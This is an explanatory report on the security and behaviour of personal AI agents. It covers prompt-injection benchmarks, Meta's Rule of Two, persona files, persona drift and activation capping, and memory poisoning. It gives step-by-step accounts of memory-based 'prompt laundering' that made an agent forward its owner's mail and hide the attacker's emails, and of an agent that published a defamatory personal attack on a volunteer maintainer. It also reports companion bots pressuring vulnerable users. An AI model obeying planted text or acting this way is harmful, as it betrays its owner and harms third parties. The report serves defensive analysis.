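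A model's measured resistance to prompt injection also depends on how old the attacks are. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks. By September, Gray Swan had updated the set, and the success rate against Opus 5 was 4.8%. In the September browser test, with Anthropic's full safeguards on, still no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and none succeeded against Fable 5.1. However, Anthropic had developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7.

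Claude Opus 5.5 came out later that month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test reported, with one weakness. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies this weakness as text that users paste in themselves. Pasted text arrives inside the user's own message, so a model might give it the user's authority. For example, an owner might paste a puzzling email into the chat to ask what it means.

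Anthropic's models change quickly, and by November Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was already reviewing the card for Fable 5.1's successor. The problem has persisted across several generations of models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of simulated office work, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. As a security company, PromptArmor has an interest in reporting high attack success figures, while Anthropic has an interest in reporting low ones.

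### The hackmyclaw test

The best evidence that people overrate the danger is a 2026 public challenge described in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026). Irarrázaval set up an OpenClaw assistant called Fiu with its own email address and invited anyone to make it reveal the contents of a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails in several languages, impersonating administrators and inventing emergencies and compliance audits, but the secrets never leaked.

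Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and its only special protection was a few lines in the prompt forbidding it to reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands or send data out in response to anything in an email. Irarrázaval saw the model refer to these rules in its reasoning and became considerably more optimistic about defending against prompt injection.

The 6,000 emails weren't independent attempts of similar quality. If they had been, the result would put the success rate below about 0.05% each, with 95% confidence. Irarrázaval points out most of the reasons they weren't. Fiu could reply to emails but was told not to, to save money, so attackers got almost no feedback and couldn't build up an attack over a conversation. At around the 500th email, Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Early on, it also processed emails in batches, and a few obvious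 attacks at the start of a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as suspicious. Irarrázaval then changed the set-up so that each email got a fresh context.

The task was also easier to defend than a real assistant's work. The prompt named the one file that needed protecting, but the mail assistant's owner can't list in advance everything in the mailbox that a stranger shouldn't see. And Fiu rarely had a good reason to follow instructions in an email, while a working assistant often does.

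VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, the same model, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without added safeguards. When it operated a computer through the graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200 attempts. The hackmyclaw result fits the coding figure well. It shows that a strong model with clear rules can withstand a large crowd of mostly one-shot attackers, which is more than many people, including Irarrázaval, expected. It provides little evidence about a patient attacker who can practise, or about an agent that browses the web by looking at the screen.

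### The Rule of Two

Meta's approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what they can achieve. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is meant to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Under the rule, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
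- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three within a single session must not operate autonomously. It needs at least supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check.

Meta's rule builds on Willison's trifecta but also covers changes of state, which are lasting changes such as deleting a file, making a payment or editing a calendar. An agent that reads web pages and can delete the owner's files, but can't send anything out, lacks one part of the trifecta. Meta's rule correctly counts it as having all three properties, since a planted instruction could make it destroy the files. Willison's own example of an attack on a mail assistant also includes a change of state, because the attacker asks for password-reset emails and then has the assistant delete them so the owner doesn't find out.

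Including state changes also adds to the number of paths. An attacker needs a source, a store and a channel to steal data, but only a source and a harmful action to destroy it. If the mail assistant can delete mail, edit the calendar and rewrite its memory, combining its three original sources with these three actions gives nine more ways to do damage, even with every outward channel closed.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot, much like the mail assistant. Dropping A means reading only emails from trusted senders, such as close friends. Dropping B means keeping the bot away from real private data, for example by running it in a test environment. Dropping C means sending only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Any of these would have stopped the theft of the bank's letters. But none of them removes A, B or C completely. A close friend, for example,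 might forward a stranger's message with the planted text in it.

### Objections to the rule

Two properties can be enough to cause harm. An agent that can browse the web and submit forms but has no access to private data can still send spam or post abuse from the owner's connection. An agent that reads outside text and private data but can't act may give its owner a false summary. For example, it may say that the bank has changed its account number, and the owner then makes the payment. An agent that reads only trusted text can still delete the wrong folder.

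Meta accepts most of this. The document lists spam, misinformation, agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the things the rule doesn't address, and adds that applying it "should not be viewed as a finish line for mitigating risk". The rule is a minimum, to be combined with older principles such as giving each program only the access it needs. A practical difficulty remains, because people can misjudge which properties an agent has. Someone applying the rule in early 2025 might easily have decided that Copilot lacked C.

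A second objection is that Meta treats a session as new when it starts with a fresh context window, which works only if nothing carries over. Suppose that on Monday the mail assistant reads web pages and saves notes to its memory file, with no access to private data. On Tuesday it works in the mailbox, reads only mail from trusted senders and can send replies. Each session has two of the three properties. But if a web page got an instruction into Monday's notes, Tuesday's session loads it, and the two sessions together have all three.

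The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated that a malicious web page could make OpenClaw run a script that planted instructions in the agent's future system prompts (MITRE, 2026). MITRE, a research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, also found in February 2026 that OpenClaw stored web text, user commands and the output of skills in the same way, without assigning them different levels of trust. OpenClaw has since added origin labels to its memory, which address part of this problem.

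One way to repair the rule is to count memory as untrustworthy input whenever an earlier session with property A could have written to it. This is logically sound, but an assistant that reads strangers' mail every hour and keeps notes on it would then have property A in nearly every session, so it could seldom combine private data with action.

The most common complaint is that useful assistants need all three properties. A mail assistant, for example, has to read messages from strangers, use information about its owner's affairs and act on the owner's behalf. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that most benchmarks use tasks that the user's request fully specifies, so a defence that ignores outside text scores well. Real agents often have to look at outside text to decide what to do next, and such defences fail in those cases.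 Meta concedes that the rule fits some sought-after uses poorly, especially background processes in which asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

The rule does have the drawback described in the complaint, but that doesn't make the combination any safer. An agent can also often follow the rule without giving up a property everywhere. Meta lets an agent change configuration during a session, for instance by reading the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. In Meta's example of a travel assistant, the agent may visit web addresses that a trusted source returns but not ones it has composed itself, because a composed address can carry data out.

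The mail assistant's owner could keep the hourly summary with similar restrictions. The assistant would read all the mail, but it could write only to the owner's private chat and couldn't save notes to memory during that session. The chat app would have to be set not to load images or previews from addresses in the summary, because EchoLeak got data out through that kind of loading. Looking up the museum's opening hours would need a separate session without access to the mailbox, because a search query can also carry private data. Replies to the school would wait as drafts until the owner woke up and approved them.

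## How a written persona shapes what the agent does

The persona file played no part in the theft of the bank's letters. But a persona can contribute to harm even without an attacker, because it influences what an agent does when it has no specific instructions.

### Where the persona comes from

Part of every persona comes from training. A newly trained language model can continue text in the voice of almost any character. Developers then train it further to play one character, a helpful, honest and harmless AI that *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) calls the Assistant. An owner can't change the trained part of the persona except by choosing another model.

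A system prompt can add a different character on top, which lasts only as long as the harness keeps sending the prompt.

An editable file such as SOUL.md also works through the system prompt, but more parties can change it. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends with an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. Attackers may also be able to change the file, and Wang, Tu and colleagues list it as a target.

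In a chat window, a persona affects only what one person reads. Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, threatened some users but couldn't carry out its threats. An agent's persona also affects whom it contacts, whether it asks permission before acting and how it responds when someone refuses a request.

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the persona file, SOUL.md, by running 13 OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Four agents differed from a default agent only in SOUL.md, and four others only in the language model. Among the four agents with different persona files, the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words. The agent with an argumentative persona used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared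 with 11 for the default agent. The four agents with different models varied less, averaging 96 to 216 words per post or comment and using 14 to 20 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the persona file is the dominant influence, which is more than the experiment can show. They wrote the four files to be as different as possible but didn't choose the models that way. The scheduled message also reminded the persona agents, but not the agents with other models, to follow SOUL.md. The count of disagreements includes words like "but" and "however". Still, a page of text clearly made a large difference to what these agents posted, and nobody supervised the individual posts.

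### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh described the case in a series of posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

The agent's operator, who later came forward anonymously, had set it up to find bugs in scientific open-source software, fix them and submit the fixes. The agent managed its own scheduled reminders to look for projects and answer comments, and the operator told it to blog frequently about its work. The operator provided little supervision. When the agent reported a comment from someone, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

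Shambaugh published the persona file that the operator shared. Near the top, it called the agent a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you". Under the heading "The Only Real Rule" it read: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

The agent submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib for an issue labelled "Good first issue". The maintainers reserve such issues for newcomers, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing this one up than fixing it would have taken. The project also requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. Shambaugh identified the contributor as an AI agent and closed the pull request. The agent replied with a link to a new post on its blog.

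The post, about 1,100 words, accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom". The agent had gone through Shambaugh's record of contributions and searched the web for personal information. It also presented some invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed "Fight back" among the lessons it had learned. It later published an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's post.

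According to the operator, the agent wrote the attack without instructions, and nobody reviewed it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator's only reply was "you should act more professional". The operator called the project a social experiment and left the agent running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology, which applied only if the experiment had harmed Shambaugh.

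### Who or what was responsible

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

The best evidence against a human posing as the agent is the account's public activity log on GitHub. Shambaugh found from it that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and that the attack appeared eight hours in. But the log can't rule out that the operator directed the agent, since that would have taken only one message. In a later interview, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh accepts that someone could have steered the agent for part of that time.

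Choosing between the 75% and 20% explanations therefore depends largely on whether we believe an anonymous operator who has an obvious reason to play down their own part. Shambaugh also points out that a troll would probably not have had the agent apologise, and that few people could have predicted how much attention the post would get. These points support the operator's account, but only the private messages between the operator and the agent could show which explanation is correct.

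Within the 75%, Shambaugh considers two possible origins for the combative persona. The operator may have written it, or the agent may have edited its own file over time. The spelling mistakes suggest that a person wrote some lines, while others read more like AI text. The operator claims not to know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared. Shambaugh suspects a mixture.

The AI-sounding lines in Rathbun's persona file may come from OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*. The guide contains a prompt that owners can paste in to have an agent rewrite its persona file, and several of the prompt's lines, including those on strong opinions, brevity and swearing, match Rathbun's almost word for word. If the prompt was already circulating in February, those lines are poor evidence that the agent's character had drifted.

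The same prompt tells the agent to delete every rule that "sounds corporate", which could easily remove a safeguard. In July 2026, OpenClaw's standard template advised agents to be careful with anything public and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. Rathbun's file contained neither line. By November, OpenClaw had changed the advice to say that agents should check before taking public actions "nobody asked for". Even that might not have stopped Rathbun, because the operator had asked for frequent blog posts.

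The persona file's contribution is also uncertain. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was and saw none of the tricks people usually need to make a model misbehave. Separate orders to blog often and to answer critics without asking may have mattered just as much. Running the agent through the same rejection many times, with this file and with the default one, would help separate these causes.

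The operator had sensibly run the agent in a sandbox, on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, so it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. This didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent published the attack through a blog it was supposed to use. The agent would probably have passed Meta's Rule of Two, since it read untrusted text and communicated with the outside world but had no access to private data. The operator also rotated between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

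### Drift away from the Assistant

A model's character can also change during a conversation without anyone editing a file, which researchers call persona drift. Lu and colleagues looked for it in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, by examining their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. With five different system prompts per role, this gave 1,200 answers for every role. They discarded answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role and averaged the activations for the rest. They did the same for the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

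v = (average for the default Assistant) − (average across the roles)

The projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures where any later activation h lies along this axis, and a higher value means a more Assistant-like state. The axis seems to capture something real about the models, because it lies close to the main direction along which the roles differ, and pushing a model's activations away from the Assistant end makes it more likely to claim a human name and life story.

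Lu and colleagues then used other AI models to play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant persona when the user wanted help with coding or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted the model's position fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect) but predicted little of the change since the previous turn (R² of 0.10). The drift seems to come from a series of messages that each draw an unusual reply, more than from momentum. In one conversation, a few practical questions brought the model back to the Assistant persona.

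Across all roles, distance from the Assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers, and models near the Assistant end very rarely gave any. Distance isn't harmful in itself, though. A model playing a demon gives more harmful answers than one playing an angel, even though the two roles are about equally far from the Assistant.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues tried activation capping. It sets a minimum τ for the projection and corrects any activation that falls below it:

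h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula adds the shortfall. Lu and colleagues set τ near the Assistant's typical value and applied the correction in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 prompts that try to get harmful answers by giving the model a role. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

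Capping still leaves about two in five of the harmful answers. It also requires access to a model's internals, which an owner who rents a commercial model doesn't have. Lu and colleagues tested three models, none of which was a frontier model or a reasoning model.

### Drift in long coding sessions

Short, simulated coding conversations may be a poor guide to agents that work for hours. The benchmark *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 57 real working sessions, mostly in software engineering, donated by their users.

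The researchers copied a session at some point, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded it, so the test couldn't influence the rest of the session. When asked about its favourite programming language, for example, a model might answer that it has no preferences in a fresh chat but choose Python after a long session. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift gap is the average score after meaningless filler of the same length minus the average score after the real session.

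On one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Drift usually appeared early and didn't keep growing. Compaction, which summarises older conversation, didn't reset it, and the average change across 169 compactions was only 0.03.

This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found little drift in coding. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen 3 32B drifted in all 57 of Ding and colleagues' sessions. Session length probably doesn't explain it either, because the drift appears so early.

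More likely, the two studies measure different things. Lu and colleagues measured a model's internal state while it answered coding requests, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask something personal. A model could stay close to the Assistant throughout the coding and still answer the personal question in a different tone. Steering activations along one axis didn't restore the normal scores in Ding and colleagues' study, which also suggests that the two studies measured different kinds of drift.

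The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main AI judge found an average gap of 0.165, but the five judges disagreed even on its direction, and their pooled result was about 1% of the scale. The judges agreed more on which models drift most. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

A preference for Python is harmless. The practical problems Ding and colleagues found were that models, mostly older ones, broke formatting instructions and gave longer answers in chat. Tool calls became slightly more accurate when the model continued the session's own task, probably because it still had the relevant files and errors in its context window. ContextEcho therefore gives little reason to think that coding agents become more dangerous over a long session, though it shows that their manner can change.

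Other agents can also influence a model's manner. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate for 20 turns and found that some, such as Claude Haiku, pulled their partners towards their own style. Rathbun's operator said it had spent time on Moltbook early on, but nobody knows whether this affected its persona file.

### When the persona drops out of the prompt

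In February 2026 a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and a customised version of OpenClaw, answered a greeting as if Paul were someone else. It also denied that it could reach its user on Discord, where they were chatting. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, at first suspected that a run of automated heartbeats had worn the persona away. But 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt, including a replay of the original conversation, produced no failures.

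The fault was in the harness. The gateway added the persona to the system prompt when starting a session but not when resuming one. In a resumed session, the model still had the conversation in which it had spoken as Paul, but not the instructions to be Paul. Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault and varied what came before the test message.

| Persona in the system prompt | What came before the test | Result |
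|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 failed |
| On the first turn only | A conversation with a person that reinforced the persona | The model treated Paul as someone else in 0 of 20 |
| Restored for the test | Turns without it | 10 of 10 worked normally |

All ten sessions with only one heartbeat failed. A conversation with a person could sustain the persona for a while, perhaps because it contained more reminders of Paul than a heartbeat did.

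A user might not notice the change. When Fraile Navarro contradicted the model, as the original user had done, it returned to normal conversation in 13 of 37 sessions. But in a test of 18 agents that seemed to have recovered, 17 answered as Claude and only 1 as Paul when the user asked "who am I talking to right now?" With the persona still in the prompt, 17 of 17 answered as Paul. Fraile Navarro refined the scoring of these answers after seeing them, but the original scoring gave a similar result.

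Claude's default character is probably safer than many personas that owners write, so the reversion itself is less worrying than the loss of everything else in the missing text. If the mail assistant's owner had put a rule against forwarding bank letters in the persona file, this fault would have removed the rule too, and the conversation might still have looked normal. However, Fraile Navarro didn't test safety rules and studied only one model and one set of software. OpenClaw now adds the persona on every turn by default, but the old behaviour is still available as a legacy mode.

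### Warm personas and vulnerable users

The most disturbing drift in Lu and colleagues' experiments occurred with simulated users in distress. Qwen promised one user permanent companionship and supported the user's plan to stop talking to everyone else. Llama missed clear signs that another user was suicidal and encouraged the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, both models suggested contact with other people.

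Companion apps deliberately give a model a warm persona and usually add memory. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study, users reported that their AI companions often expressed needs of their own. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. When another user complained about studying, the companion turned the conversation to its own worries. Participants felt obliged to comfort their companions and to stay in the relationship or return to it.

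Some of these companions also messaged their users first. OpenClaw's heartbeat gives any personal agent the same ability.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, warns that a chatbot's memory of personal details and shared history can deepen emotional bonds. It recommends letting users delete memories and leave without emotional pressure, and designing companions never to express jealousy or distress when a user leaves.

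Interviews can't show how common these experiences are, or whether companions make people lonely or attract people who already are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some studies link heavy use of companions to greater loneliness and dependence, while others find less loneliness or no measurable effect. The same report cites platform data suggesting that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. Even an uncommon failure could therefore affect many vulnerable people.

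### Safety layer or suggestion

Some evidence supports treating the persona file as a safety layer. The few lines of rules in Irarrázaval's assistant held up against more than 6,000 emails, and Wilson and colleagues' agents followed their persona files closely. A file that controls how much an agent argues probably also affects whether it asks permission.

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) takes the opposite view. It analyzes OpenClaw's code and classes the rules in SOUL.md as a soft constraint, because they take effect only through the model's interpretation and a well-made injection can override them. It calls for fixed permission checks when the agent uses a tool. One reader of Shambaugh's posts called a persona file without such checks a "suggestion box", though that reader was promoting a rival agent with built-in approval.

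Rathbun's file supports the sceptics, and no injection was involved. The file's "only real rule" was not to be an asshole, but the agent published the attack anyway. The rule was vague, and the same file contained an instruction to push back. A model has to weigh such instructions against each other every time, and the owner sees the result only afterwards.

"Suggestion" still seems too weak a word for text that can change an agent's behaviour this much. A persona file is a good place to set an agent's usual conduct, and owners should keep the lines about asking first, but they should not rely on it for a rule that must never fail. OpenClaw advises against filling SOUL.md with security policy and recommends putting operating rules in AGENTS.md, but that file is also text that the model reads, so rules there can fail too.

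A fixed check might not have protected Shambaugh either. Ordinary code can hold every blog post for approval, but it can't easily distinguish a progress report from an attack, so the decision would have gone to an operator who had told the agent not to ask.

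## How memory carries attacks and mistakes into later sessions

An instruction planted in an email normally works only while the email is in the context window. If the model ignores it, the attack ends with that turn. But an agent with memory may save part of the email in a note and load that note in later sessions, when the email is gone. The agent's own mistakes can persist in the same way.

### How text loses its warning labels

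In *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering*, Walsh (2026), who works for the security company IronCore Labs, describes an attempt to steal mail from an OpenClaw agent very similar to the mail assistant. The agent ran on GPT-5.4 and summarised new email every hour.

Direct attacks failed. OpenClaw puts markers around text from outside and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. The model recognised many of the emails as injection attempts and warned the owner. It forwarded nothing, even when an email partly fooled it. But the agent was also keeping notes, and the attack moved through them in four steps:

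1. An email arrives between the markers, and the model judges it suspicious.
2. The agent records the gist in the day's notes, for instance as a to-do item or a reminder about company policy. It copies neither the markers nor its own suspicion.
3. Every few days, OpenClaw's dreaming pass moves facts that recur in the daily notes into MEMORY.md.
4. The harness loads MEMORY.md into every session, including the hourly task, where a stranger's claim now sits among the owner's own facts.

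Walsh calls this prompt laundering. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) defines laundering more generally, as a change that erases a text's untrusted origin but preserves its effect on behaviour.

The hourly task didn't load the daily notes, so Walsh had to get the false facts into long-term memory. Repeating a fact in emails spaced out over time was enough, and it rarely took more than four. In the decisive case, the agent didn't wait for dreaming. After the third email, the hourly task edited the day's notes, MEMORY.md and the owner's profile in USER.md to record that Walsh's outside address belonged to the owner.

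From then on, Walsh could send orders from that address. The agent changed its mail script to forward the owner's new mail to Walsh. It also rewrote its hourly instructions to leave Walsh's emails out of the summaries.

This is one person's account of one model, with no count of failed attempts, and IronCore Labs has an interest in showing that agents are insecure. Walsh read the agent's logs to find out why the first orders had failed. A real attacker couldn't do that on someone else's machine, but could practise on their own copy. The owner had a fair chance of noticing the attack, because the early summaries mentioned each attack email. But an owner who deleted those emails would probably have thought the problem was solved, even though the notes were still there.

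OpenClaw's newer origin labels should help with the third step, but they should help less when the agent edits MEMORY.md directly, as it did here. A more careful model might not help much either because, as Walsh points out, a model can't tell from a sentence whether an address belongs to the owner.

### Capability, identity and knowledge

Walsh's agent ended up with a false memory, a false entry in the owner's profile and a corrupted script. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues divide an agent's persistent state along similar lines, into capability, identity and knowledge. Capability consists of the agent's skills, including their scripts. Identity covers the persona, the owner's profile and the operating rules. Knowledge is mainly the long-term memory in MEMORY.md.

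In April 2026, researchers reported tests on a live OpenClaw agent connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe (in test mode) and the files on a Mac Mini. Six of the 12 scenarios involve leaking private data, such as a passport scan or psychiatric notes. The other six involve actions that are hard to undo, such as cancelling subscriptions or deleting the agent's own workspace. The researchers controlled every account used in the tests.

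Most of the attacks span two sessions. In the first, the attacker plants something in the agent's persistent state, and in the second, an innocent-sounding request triggers it. In one example, a false memory records that the owner regularly refunds recent charges. When a later message asks for the usual refunds, the agent pays out $868 without checking. Without the false memory, the agent treats a batch of refunds as a serious step and asks first.

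The identity attacks change whom the agent trusts, for instance by listing an attacker's web address as the owner's backup location. In one capability attack, a skill that looks up the owner's internet address also deletes the workspace in the background.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation or more information. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks, averaged over five runs.

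| Part poisoned | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 36.7 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 24.6 |
| Knowledge | 89.2 | 83.3 | 80.8 | 44.2 | 74.4 |
| Identity | 85.4 | 75.4 | 63.1 | 33.1 | 64.3 |
| Capability | 88.5 | 71.5 | 57.7 | 55.4 | 68.3 |

The test's design may explain some of the increase. If a request mentions "my backup location" and no file gives one, the agent has to ask, and the test counts asking as a successful defence. That doesn't explain the refunds, because the agent already had everything it needed to make them.

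The averages for capability combine very different results for text and code. When the attack was in a skill's written instructions, it succeeded 75% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 but only 3% with Opus 4.6. When it was in a script, it succeeded 100% of the time with both, because the models ran the code without reading it. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the script first and refused, which brought the rate down to 77%. Models released since then may be better at rejecting bad instructions, but that won't help if they run scripts without reading them.

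### Who planted the poison

Wang and colleagues also report that in the first session, the agents accepted between 88% and 100% of the false memories, depending on the model, and between 65% and 96% of the changes to identity files. Installing a skill always counted as success.

These figures are weak evidence about remote attackers, because the test program sent its prompts over Telegram, the owner's chat channel. Wang and colleagues' project page shows one of these prompts, an ordinary user message asking the agent to add a note to MEMORY.md. An assistant must accept such requests from its owner to be useful, and the agent had every reason to think this one came from its owner.

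The first-session figures therefore apply to someone who has already got into the owner's chat, or who belongs to a group chat whose members share the agent's authority. The second-session figures are more widely useful because it shouldn't matter much how a false memory got into MEMORY.md. Once it was there, the harmful action followed in 80–100% of cases, though the owner still has to make a request that sets it off. The channel matters less for malicious skills, because an attacker can publish a skill and wait for owners to install it. Wang and colleagues cite two reports of real malicious skills on ClawHub, a site for sharing OpenClaw skills.

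Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) come closer to the remote case in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. Their attacker can only plant text in pages, emails, files and other material that the agent reads, and can't write to the owner's chat or see the memory. They tested OpenClaw and another personal agent, Hermes, both running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The last column below multiplies the two rates for each type of attack and averages the results.

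| Agent | Written to memory | Affected a later session, once written | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | about 5% |
| Hermes | 67% | 65% | about 43% |

Hermes saves memories more readily than OpenClaw and loads them into every session. Dash and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's low second figure, 17%, to its searching memory only when the model triggers a search. That is true of its daily notes but not of its long-term memory file, MEMORY.md, so the figure may understate the harm from poisoned text that reaches that file. They also simplified delivery for email, chat and web pages by pasting the attack text next to the user's request and labelling it untrusted.

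Some of the attacks contained only a false statement worded like ordinary background knowledge, with no instruction. OpenClaw stored 8% of these and Hermes stored 65%. Such attacks are also hard to filter. The best of four injection detectors caught 84% of the attacks that had obvious signs, such as commands or repetition, but only 43% of those that read like normal facts or records.

An attacker who refines the wording of an attack can succeed much more often. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) had one AI model repeatedly reword an attack, guided by another model's criticism, until assistants reliably stored a false memory from a document the user had shared. GPT-5.5 stored 4% of false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs when the attack was adapted from earlier work, and 99.8% when the wording was optimised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64% of those memories,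 but only 6.5% of memories meant to influence later actions. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of the successful attacks on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, where 24 of 25 worked on each.

When the user later asked about a related topic, a separate model that managed the memory retrieved the false entry 90–98% of the time, compared with 3–18% for unrelated topics. On related topics, the assistant then acted on the entry in 42–89% of cases. The whole chain for these topics, from document to harmful action by an agent, succeeded 3–66% of the time, depending on the model.

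So a remote attacker can sometimes match the acceptance rates that Wang and colleagues got through the owner's chat, but only with effort and against some models. Their own experiment doesn't show this, and their 64–74% doesn't measure the chance that a malicious email succeeds.

### Defences for persistent state

Wang and colleagues tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest attack success rates. One added safety facts to MEMORY.md, for example that refunds are irreversible. Another added principles to AGENTS.md, such as confirming before acting on outside systems. The third was a skill called GuardianClaw, a checklist for the agent to follow before any action with real consequences. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

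| Defence | No poisoning | Knowledge | Identity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Safety facts | 8.3 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 76.9 |
| Safety principles | 13.3 | 55.0 | 49.2 | 75.4 |
| Checklist skill | 1.7 | 17.5 | 9.2 | 63.8 |

The checklist worked best, probably because it concerns the action itself. The agent uses it to check whether the action follows from a clear instruction by the owner, rather than from stored notes or inferred habits alone. But it worked well only when the test program loaded it at the start of each session. When it was only installed as a skill, the agent didn't open it on its own, and knowledge attacks still succeeded 72% of the time. Even when loaded, the checklist did little against malicious scripts.

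A fourth measure, file protection, is an instruction to show the owner any proposed memory change that could affect later sessions and wait for approval. It cut the acceptance rate for malicious changes to knowledge and identity files from 87% to 5%, but it also cut the rate for legitimate changes, such as recording a refund policy, from 100% to about 6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to learn conflicts with its safety, because current models can't reliably tell good updates from bad ones.

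The conflict is real, but these numbers may exaggerate it. The instruction told the agent to wait for approval, so many of the "blocked" legitimate changes may only have been waiting for it. Walsh recommends a similar approach, a queue that holds new memories until the owner approves them. This would take some of the owner's attention but wouldn't stop the agent from learning. It works less well for an agent that runs overnight, and an owner with dozens of notes to approve may stop reading them. Walsh also advises owners to keep a version history of the memory files and make as many files as possible read-only to the agent.

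Another approach is to store everything but rank memories from untrusted sources lower when the agent searches. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) found that any penalty large enough to stop an attacker who can shape the text also shut out untrusted material altogether. The mail assistant could hardly use such a system, because much of what it needs to remember, such as the date of the museum trip, comes from other people's emails.

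Owners also need a way to clean up after an attack. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, model and memory system. The malicious content stayed in memory in 84% of cases and later caused the intended harm in 50%. The attack text came from files or directly from a user, so these aren't rates for remote attackers alone.

When the researchers then asked the agent to repair its memory, it removed or neutralised the malicious entry 86% of the time, but it did so only 56% of the time without losing any good memories it was supposed to keep. With OpenClaw's own memory system, the second figure ranged from 46% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 88% with GPT-5.5.

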